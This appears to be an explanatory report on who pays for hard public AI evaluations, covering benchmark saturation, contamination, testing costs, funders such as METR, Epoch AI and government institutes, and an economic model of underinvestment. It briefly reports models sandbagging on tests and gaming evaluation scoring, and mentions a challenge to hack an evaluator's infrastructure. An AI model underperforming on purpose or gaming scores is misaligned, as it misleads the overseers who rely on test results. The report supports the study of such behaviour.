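# Who should pay for hard public AI evaluations, and what breaks when no one does

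## What a hard public evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), run evaluations before they release a model, and a growing number of outside bodies run their own. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they make high-stakes decisions about releasing models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

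A hard public evaluation is a test that the best current models do not yet pass and whose method and results are open to everyone. These tests are expensive to make and go out of date quickly, so it matters who pays for them.

### The basic terms

People in the field use the word "evaluation" in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, uses it for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for testing as a whole. The broader meaning suits a discussion of money better, because much of the money goes on things other than question sets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several of these. In agent tasks, a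 model works through many steps with software tools, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, domain experts probe a model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can be compared. MMLU, for years the standard example, consists of thousands of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question is an item, and a model's score is the share of items it answers correctly. Other benchmarks need more elaborate scoring rules. For open-ended answers, experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and a second AI model usually applies it.

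A human baseline, the measured performance or working time of skilled people on the same tasks, helps readers judge whether a score of 10%, for example, is poor or remarkable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, bases its best-known measure on one. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For each AI model, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run unattended.

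A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them or puts an upper limit on their ability. MMLU has been saturated for some time. Several leading models score above 90, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though it adds that a developer may omit a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost or positioning.

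*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, with the gap that chance alone might produce. The standard error of a score s is √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the square root of the number of items, which stops very large benchmarks from dominating. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and SE combines the standard errors of the two scores. On a benchmark of 10,000 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, the index would be close to zero.

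Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to have a higher index. This count needs some care because the index measures how closely scores cluster at any level, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 30% would also have a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, because a better model may yet pull ahead. Saturation isn't always bad, either. If the benchmark was a valid test of some task, a cluster of near-perfect scores may mean that models have mastered the task.

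Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants, leak into a model's training data. The model's score then measures memory as well as skill. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 correctly filled in masked MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

Contamination and faulty items can spoil the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI, which had curated the set, stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that problems and their solutions had leaked into models' training data and that the scoring was flawed. Staff audited 27.6% of the problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark, had test cases that reject working solutions. The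 best score at the time, 80.9%, may therefore have been very close to the highest a model could earn legitimately.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

Difficulty matters because passing a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's ability, while safety claims usually need an upper bound. A model that passes without cheating or having memorised the answer has shown that it can do that task. A safety claim is usually that a model cannot do something, such as run a serious cyberattack unaided.

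Testers often cannot try X itself, since the attempt could do real damage. They look instead for a stand-in task that anything capable of X should also be able to do. If the model fails the stand-in, X is out of its reach. If the model passes, nothing follows about X in either direction, and the tester has to find a harder stand-in. An easy test can therefore never support the claim about a strong model, however carefully its makers built it. (The step from stand-in to X is itself an assumption, and the AI Security Institute asks for expert evidence that the proxy is a fair one.)

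This has already happened. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes the release of Claude Opus 4.6 early that year. For earlier models, Anthropic had used evaluations to rule out the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, a stricter tier of its safety policy. Opus 4.6 maxed out those evaluations. Anthropic instead kept the model below ASL-4 based on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The researchers may well have been right, but outsiders had only their opinion to rely on and no test to repeat.

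Something similar had happened with biology in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests no longer provided evidence against this risk, but they had not shown that the models would give such help.

The same loss appears in METR's results as a wider margin of error. Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of METR's tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much, and that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been a statistical artefact. In May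 2026 METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

A hard test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model cannot do something. A model may fail because the tester wrote poor prompts, withheld useful tools or allowed too little computing time. Trying to bring out what a model can really do is called elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own capability result is only a lower bound, since someone with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim in an academic paper is really a claim about one test configuration if the paper leaves out how the model was elicited. Models can also underperform on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.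 How strongly a failure on a hard evaluation supports a "cannot" claim therefore depends on how hard the tester tried to elicit the capability, which readers can judge only if the tester publishes the method.

A test can also be too hard. If every model scores zero, the result still supports the claim that the models cannot do the tasks, but it cannot be used to rank them or to tell whether one is close to succeeding. The most useful suites include items at a range of difficulties, including some that no model can yet solve.

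### Three meanings of "public"

People call an evaluation public for three different reasons, and the three often come apart.

The items in a public evaluation may be published. Anyone can download MMLU, check its questions for errors and run it on a new model, but they can also train a model on it.

An evaluator can publish its method and results while keeping most items hidden. METR, for example, puts its analysis code and raw data online, but only about 15% of its tasks are publicly available, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR can therefore check how much its results depend on the public tasks by dropping them. For most models the 50% time horizon hardly changes, but for Opus 4.6 it falls by 40%, because the model did very well on one public set of tasks. METR thinks those scores look legitimate.

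Public money can also fund a hard public evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a testing programme that will cover leading models from universities and industry, as well as open-source ones, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map v1.0*. Although taxpayers fund the programme, it keeps models from seeing the test data in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

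"Hard public evaluation" uses the second meaning. An evaluation can meet it with hidden items and private funding, but not by publishing only a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside testers typically work for developers under bespoke, confidential contracts, and that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, often omit details of the method. A reader of such a card may learn that somebody tested the model but be unable to tell how hard the test was.

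### Four jobs that someone must pay for

*BetterBench* (2024) divides the life of a benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, describes the tester's work of choosing a benchmark, running it, then analysing and reporting the results. Together they cover four jobs: building the test, running it on each new model, maintaining it and interpreting the results.

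Building an evaluation means writing the tasks, checking that each has a correct solution, writing the code or rubric that scores it, and timing skilled people for the human baseline. For long tasks, the human baseline alone takes many hours of specialists' time. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified show why the tasks need checking.

Running an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks for each model. METR first sets up access to the model and tries different "scaffolds", software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, on a small development set of tasks. It then launches six independent attempts at each task in a separate test set, around a thousand runs in all. These should take about a day, but infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair. Programs and people then look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and several reviewers settle the doubtful cases before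 the analysis begins. Because its capacity is limited, METR skips some releases.

Tests also need upkeep, because AI models can outgrow them. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR built a larger suite, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes as nearly saturated. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that makers set up version control and plan for a benchmark's retirement when they create it. Someone has to stay around to do this work, and Wohnig and colleagues remark that even LiveBench, which is updated monthly, relies on the goodwill of a single team.

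Interpretation is the easiest job to forget. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions outside it. The second figure is usually the one people want, and it is less certain. METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are also noisy. By one estimate, correcting for the noise would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Interpretation also includes judging risk from a score, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a danger does not show that the danger is low.

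The jobs partly overlap. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes blurred, as when a tester repairs a broken task halfway through a run. But a funder pays for the jobs at different times. Building requires a large outlay at the start, running and interpreting must be paid for again with every important model, and upkeep continues for as long as anyone relies on the test.

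### Who does the work

Five kinds of organization do these jobs. Developers test their own models and, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, decide who else gets access to them and in what form. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research build and run tests of models they did not make. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, test models and can draw on national security expertise that others lack. University groups build many of the benchmarks that others use, including the original SWE-bench. Commercial testers sell evaluations or use them to attract customers, as Scale AI does with a leaderboard whose test items it keeps private.

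The organization that funds an evaluation need not be the one that builds it. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways to get an evaluation built: a government can build it in-house, a government can hire a contractor, a third party can build it with a grant, or an AI company can build it directly.

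## What evaluations cost and who pays now

Building a hard evaluation mostly takes expert time, and running one mostly takes computing power. The two bills often go to different people.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects running costs from many benchmarks and converts computing time into dollars. The costs of building evaluations are harder to find, and the available figures come mostly from testers' remarks, such as those in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The table gives the main figures, all approximate.

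| Stage | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | $100,000 |
| Building | Two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours | over $1 million |
| Building | One unpublished software flaw for a cyber test | $50,000–$100,000 |
| Running | HELM (2022): one language model, 42 sets of questions and tasks | $85–$10,926 |
| Running | SWE-bench Verified Mini: one agent, 50 software bugs | $4–$1,600 |
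| Running | GAIA: one agent, a set of general research tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| Running | MLE-bench: one agent, one attempt at 75 machine-learning contests | $5,500 |
| Running | PaperBench: one agent, 20 research papers to replicate | $9,500 |
| Running | Holistic Agent Leaderboard: nine models, nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs | $40,000 |
| Running | The same leaderboard with every run repeated eight times | $320,000 |

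### Building a test

GPQA's price shocked many academics in 2024, but question sets are among the cheaper kinds of hard test. Tests of long agent tasks cost more because people have to do the tasks. One estimate from early 2026 is for a modest extension of METR's suite, with two people attempting each of 50 new 32-hour tasks.

50 tasks × 2 people = 100 attempts

100 attempts × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

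$1,000,000 ÷ 3,200 hours ≈ $313 an hour

The $1 million estimate for 3,200 hours of work assumes a rate of about $313 an hour. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $320,000. The higher rate is plausible if it also covers recruiting specialists, checking their work and paying for failed attempts. METR uses only successful attempts, so if half of all attempts failed after the full 32 hours, getting two successes per task would take 6,400 hours.

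Even then, the baseline would rest on little data. If one person finished a task in 20 hours and another in 50, the geometric mean would be about 32 hours, and a third person's time could change it considerably. The sum also leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. For comparison, RE-Bench, METR's earlier set of seven research engineering tasks, had 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or 568 hours at most.

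Even a fully funded test takes time to build. At 40 hours a week, 3,200 hours of work takes one person 80 weeks, or 20 specialists four weeks if they are all available at once. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a test can be close to saturation by the time it is ready.

Some cybersecurity tests need information that is sold only on the market for unpublished security flaws. Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten items would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. They would also go out of date quickly, because once somebody publishes a flaw, it no longer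 tests whether a model can discover one.

One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the model could also attack software that people depend on.

### Running a test

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is an academic project that runs AI agents on existing benchmarks under the same conditions. Its 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. The runs covered 81 pairings of a model with a benchmark, at an average of about $494 each.

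The cost of running one agent on one benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude across the leaderboard, a spread that these averages hide. One reason is that developers charge different prices for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Another is that some scaffolds make a model read and write far more than others do. Spending more didn't reliably bring a better score. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

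Tests that involve training a model have a minimum cost regardless of the scaffold. Each MLE-bench attempt gives the agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 contests, or 1,800 GPU-hours. At $1.50 an hour, that costs $2,700, and the agent's tokens bring the total to about $5,500. Most of PaperBench's cost is for tokens, at about $400 for each of the 20 papers, plus $66 a paper for a second model to grade the work.

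These sums are trivial for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but not for a university group. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost over $150,000. Outside testers also face limits on access that more money wouldn't remove. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers.

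### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Testers can make a large question set much cheaper to run by asking only some of the questions. Many are redundant, since a model that answers one correctly will usually answer similar ones correctly. Researchers who re-examined HELM, an early suite of language-model tests, found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and kept the error to about 2%. A random sample of 100 questions could have a standard error of up to five points, so the saving depended on choosing questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

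For agent tests, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports savings of only 2 to 3.5 times. A suite may have only 50 tasks, which is too few to cut a hundredfold. Each task is also a long chain of steps that can go wrong by chance, so a single result is noisier than the answer to a multiple-choice question. If an agent passes half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is about seven percentage points. With 20 tasks, it is about 11.

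The best method so far keeps only the tasks that past agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time. This works well for ranking, because tasks that all models pass or all models fail don't separate them. But a tester who wants evidence that a model cannot do something still has to pay for the tasks that every model fails, which are often the longest and most expensive in the suite.

When a test requires training a model, there is no general way to run only a sample of it. The Well, a benchmark for models of physical systems such as fluids and supernovae, requires 80 separate 12-hour training runs for each new design. Evaluating a design can therefore take 80 times as much computing as training it once.

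Benchmark builders can sometimes reduce other researchers' computing costs by doing more of the computation themselves in advance. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that design neural networks automatically, used over 100 years of processor time to train the candidate networks and published the results as a table. Other researchers could then look up a result that would have taken them from one to more than 100 processor-hours to compute. This worked because the set of possible networks was fixed. The same approach won't work for agents on open-ended tasks, because nobody can tabulate in advance what they will do.

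### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a success rate of 60% on a single run can fall to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be 0.6⁸, or under 2%. Agents must therefore be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a single run can't show which tasks are which.

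Running each task eight times instead of once raises the cost of HAL from $40,000 to $320,000 and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to about $76,000. The repetition reduces the noise between runs only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and does not reduce the noise that comes from having few tasks. Most published agent scores come from single runs. HAL stopped evaluating new models for a time to work on reliability, so its users went without scores for new models during that period.

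Some of the spending is avoidable. If a developer pays for a set of runs but the published result is a single number, with no record of the individual runs, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to repeat some of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluations, has created a common format for sharing these records. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the sampling methods combined.

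### The worst time to buy

The price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to Cottier (2025) in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, so waiting might seem to solve the cost problem. The range comes from benchmark results such as the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions, and Cottier doubts that anyone can say whether prices will keep falling at that rate.

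But the newest models perform better the longer they reason, so measuring the most a model can do requires paying for a lot of reasoning at current prices. Suppose a new model can do some dangerous task for $1,000 worth of computing. A year later the same task might cost $111 at the slow end of Cottier's range and $1.11 at the fast end. A tester who waits would pay much less, but by then a great many people may be able to afford the capability. Cottier puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

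### A cost that recurs

A million dollars would be cheap for a test that stayed hard for 20 years, but tests can become outdated much sooner. GPQA was very difficult for models in early 2024 and was becoming saturated about a year later.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the features that make some benchmarks last longer than others. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the final 60. Of the 29 benchmarks with high saturation, 14 were in the highest band, where the top five models are almost impossible to tell apart.

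Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had high saturation, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a weak trend that isn't statistically significant. The 43% matters more to a funder, because it means a new benchmark has a substantial chance of becoming unable to distinguish the best models within two years. If a million-dollar set of human baselines lasts two years, it costs $500,000 a year, not counting the cost of running models.

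The properties that seemed to limit saturation are expensive. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and so were those that experts had written or selected, although the expert-made ones also differed in age, which makes that comparison less certain. Cheaper measures made no clear difference. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with hidden test items were not visibly less saturated, though only four of the 60 hid them.

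The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. When Akhtar and colleagues varied the weight their index gives to benchmark size, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same band out of five. The sample also leans towards famous benchmarks, which developers have had the most reason to optimise for. The study is good evidence that saturation is common and comes early, but weaker evidence that the share is 48% rather than, say, 35% or 60%.

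### What system cards reveal about payers

Developers pay for most of the evaluations in their own reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so, roughly two per card, had an outside evaluator.

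The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some developers also funded the evaluators that were helping to evaluate them. The evaluators' money came from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some repetition would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, since there are few funders and few evaluators. The study compared the pattern with random allocation and found significantly more concentration than chance would produce.

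The study can cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write their own system cards, so the sample may not include unflattering tests that they omit or tests that outsiders run after release. The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to spending, because months of red-teaming by biologists and an afternoon's run of a question set might each count as one. When a developer runs a university's benchmark in-house, it pays for the computing, but a research grant may have paid for the questions. The 68% is best read as developers' share of the testing that they report, which may be quite far from their share of total spending.

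A companion study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party evaluations, covering subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas. The study suggests that what developers publish leaves out much of the third-party work.

The pool of outside evaluators for dangerous capabilities, however, is small. Besides METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes, *Frontier AI Auditing* names only two, SecureBio and Irregular.

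### METR's money

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

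In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. These are promises that may cover several years, so the total isn't an annual budget. The money also has to pay for much more than hard tests, including investigations of AI incidents and studies of the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. Staff are a major expense because METR competes for researchers with the companies it evaluates, which pay extremely well.

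METR's *Progress Report* (2026) indicates what METR produced with donors' money between March and June. It published a risk report that drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that report, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, for the part on capabilities, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and gave away Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit now uses.

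METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than it used to have. But it accepts free tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't give a dollar value. A suite of about a thousand long runs for every new model would be a noticeable expense at ordinary prices, so the developers in effect pay part of the running cost.

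### Epoch AI's money

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that researches trends in AI and makes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It takes donations and sells services to AI companies, and it publishes a list of both.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave roughly 96% of the donated money listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Its nine grants since June 2022 add up to $47.8 million. The latest, in October 2026, was $22.7 million. The other donations with published amounts come to about $2.2 million. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no figure for a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

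Most of this money is for general support, and only a few entries show what a benchmark itself costs. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving added $600,000 for computing alone.

Epoch AI's clients are more varied. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for evaluations of their models, and OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. METR hired Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark, and the EU AI Office and the UK's science ministry have paid it for advice. Its client list also includes investment firms such as Bridgewater and Sequoia. The list gives no prices and may omit jobs under $30,000, so outsiders can't work out what share of Epoch AI's income comes from developers. Epoch AI says only that most of its funding comes from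 grants and donations.

For paid work, Epoch AI asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes, and it prefers work that it can make public. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into its public research. It also holds some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects its work to matter most if those companies do well.

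### Government budgets

The UK spends far more on its evaluation body than the US does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set the AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, an amount it describes as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and the tests are becoming more expensive.

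The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. Its budget also funds research on safeguards and, as AISI reports, over £15 million in grants to others, so dividing the budget by the number of models would be misleading.

In the US, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding for the current year at $11.0 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of the House of Representatives, gives $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. On any of these figures, METR's donors promised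 more in six months than CAISI receives in four years.

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027 and to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Authorisation only permits the spending, and a separate appropriations bill has to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

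Public funding doesn't guarantee that evaluation results will be published. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) described CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Other people therefore can't learn much from any tests it now runs on new models.

The EU buys most of its known evaluation work from contractors. In 2025 the European Commission opened a €9,080,000 tender, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes as technical help for the AI Office in judging the risks of general-purpose models. Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million. The first runs for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead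 EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, and if the others are as long, the programme would cost about €3 million a year. This doesn't include the AI Office's own staff, so it can't be compared directly with the British and American budgets. The contractors will build new evaluation tools, but these will be private to the Commission, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice.

Governments often hire the same few evaluators. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that works on biological threats, belongs to the group that won the EU's first lot, and it already had a contract with CAISI for similar tests. Philanthropy funds some of the work that governments don't. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for six months of manipulation tests. The grant pays for measurements that the EU AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in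 August 2026, so donors are covering part of the cost of applying EU law.

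## Does the market produce too few hard evaluations?

Economic theory gives a reason to expect too few hard evaluations. Once somebody publishes a test's method and results, regulators, customers, journalists and rival developers can all use them, most without paying.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay. An oil reserve is both, so it is a private good. Academic journals are excludable but not rival (a club good), and fish in the open ocean are rival but not excludable (a common good). A stable climate is neither, so it is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they help to pay, so each is tempted to wait for others to pay. The same free-riding affects AI safety in general, because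 a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but receives only part of the benefit.

A published evaluation is close to a public good because any number of people can read the results, but a developer that trains on the test items spoils them for everyone else. Few people may therefore want to pay for a published test, and developers may have little reason to avoid training on it.

### A model of a test that wears out

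Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into equations. Each AI system has a true quality q, which nobody can observe directly. People see only a score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, for example from leaked items, and ε is random noise with variance σ². B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well it separates the best current models. The noise adds σ²/B² to the variance of the score, so halving B quadruples that part of the variance. Raising B does not reduce ξ, however, so a benchmark could separate models sharply and still favour the wrong ones.

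Validity is a sum over the benchmark's items:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

For each item, ω is its weight and θ its difficulty, while c is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks when θ equals c, so an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the best models' ability. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far leaks or deliberate optimisation have exposed the item. A fully exposed item adds nothing to B. As models improve, c rises above the difficulty of older items, and B falls even though the test hasn't changed.

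This definition suits ranking models better than assessing safety, because φ gives little weight to items that every model fails. Those items are evidence of what models cannot do, and counting that value would probably strengthen the case for more spending.

To restore B, the maker needs new items with a difficulty near c. Esposito and Zhang assume that an item's cost rises more and more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer people can write harder items and check the answers. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred leading experts, since most of the annotators' items would be too easy.

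Their evidence on scarcity comes from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15 to 25% more an hour than in their main jobs, and those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50% more. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

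These data come from an interested party. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and its chief executive, Ali Ansari, co-wrote *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). micro1 says it sells expert data and evaluation to frontier developers and has annualised revenue of more than $200 million (micro1, *Ali Ansari*). It would gain if governments or developers bought more expert-written tests.

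The figures may still be accurate, but higher pay for harder work doesn't show that anyone buys too little of it. The figures also cover training work, not only tests. A premium of 35 to 50% is arguably small, since if paying 50% more is enough to hire a top specialist, buyers can still get a good deal of expertise.

In the last part of the model, a planner acting for society chooses the investment I that maximises V(B) − C(I), the social value of a valid test minus its cost. A private producer maximises αV(B) − C(I), where α is appropriability, the share of the social value that the producer can capture. The producer counts all of the cost but only part of the benefit, so it invests less than the planner would.

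This conclusion follows almost automatically from the assumption that α is below 1. The practical question is how far below 1 it is. Esposito and Zhang list that as an open question, along with whether α varies by subject.

### An example in dollars

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending I million dollars on hard tests is worth 20√I million dollars to society. The square root makes the first tests worth much more than later ones. An extra dollar brings 10/√I dollars of value, so society should keep spending until 10/√I = 1, at $100 million.

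A producer who captures 20% of the value receives 4√I. An extra dollar then brings the producer 2/√I, and it stops at $4 million.

Now suppose five developers each capture 10% of the social value. Each receives 2√I, no matter who paid for the tests. A developer acting alone would spend $1 million, and once total spending reaches that level, none of the others has a reason to add to it. If the five decide together, they count their combined benefit of 10√I, half of the social value, and spend $25 million.

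| Who decides | Share of value counted | Total spending | Social value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | $100m | $200m | $100m |
| Five developers together | 50% | $25m | $100m | $75m |
| One producer | 20% | $4m | $40m | $36m |
| Five developers separately | 10% each | $1m | $20m | $19m |

The pool spends a quarter of the ideal amount but achieves three-quarters of the possible net benefit, because the early tests are worth most. If the five split the bill equally, each pays $5 million and receives $10 million, a net gain of $5 million. If one dropped out, the other four would still spend $16 million, and the dropout would receive $8 million without paying anything. Each member therefore gains more by leaving, so a voluntary pool may have trouble keeping its members.

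A single actor with a large enough stake can avoid this problem. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do, and suggest that this may sometimes describe powerful states. In the example, a government that counted 60% of the value would spend $36 million alone, more than all five developers together.

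The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the square root of spending. If value grew with the fourth root instead, the producer with a 20% share would spend about 12% of the ideal amount rather than 4%. The producer underspends in both cases, but nobody knows how value actually grows with spending.

### Tests that flatter their makers

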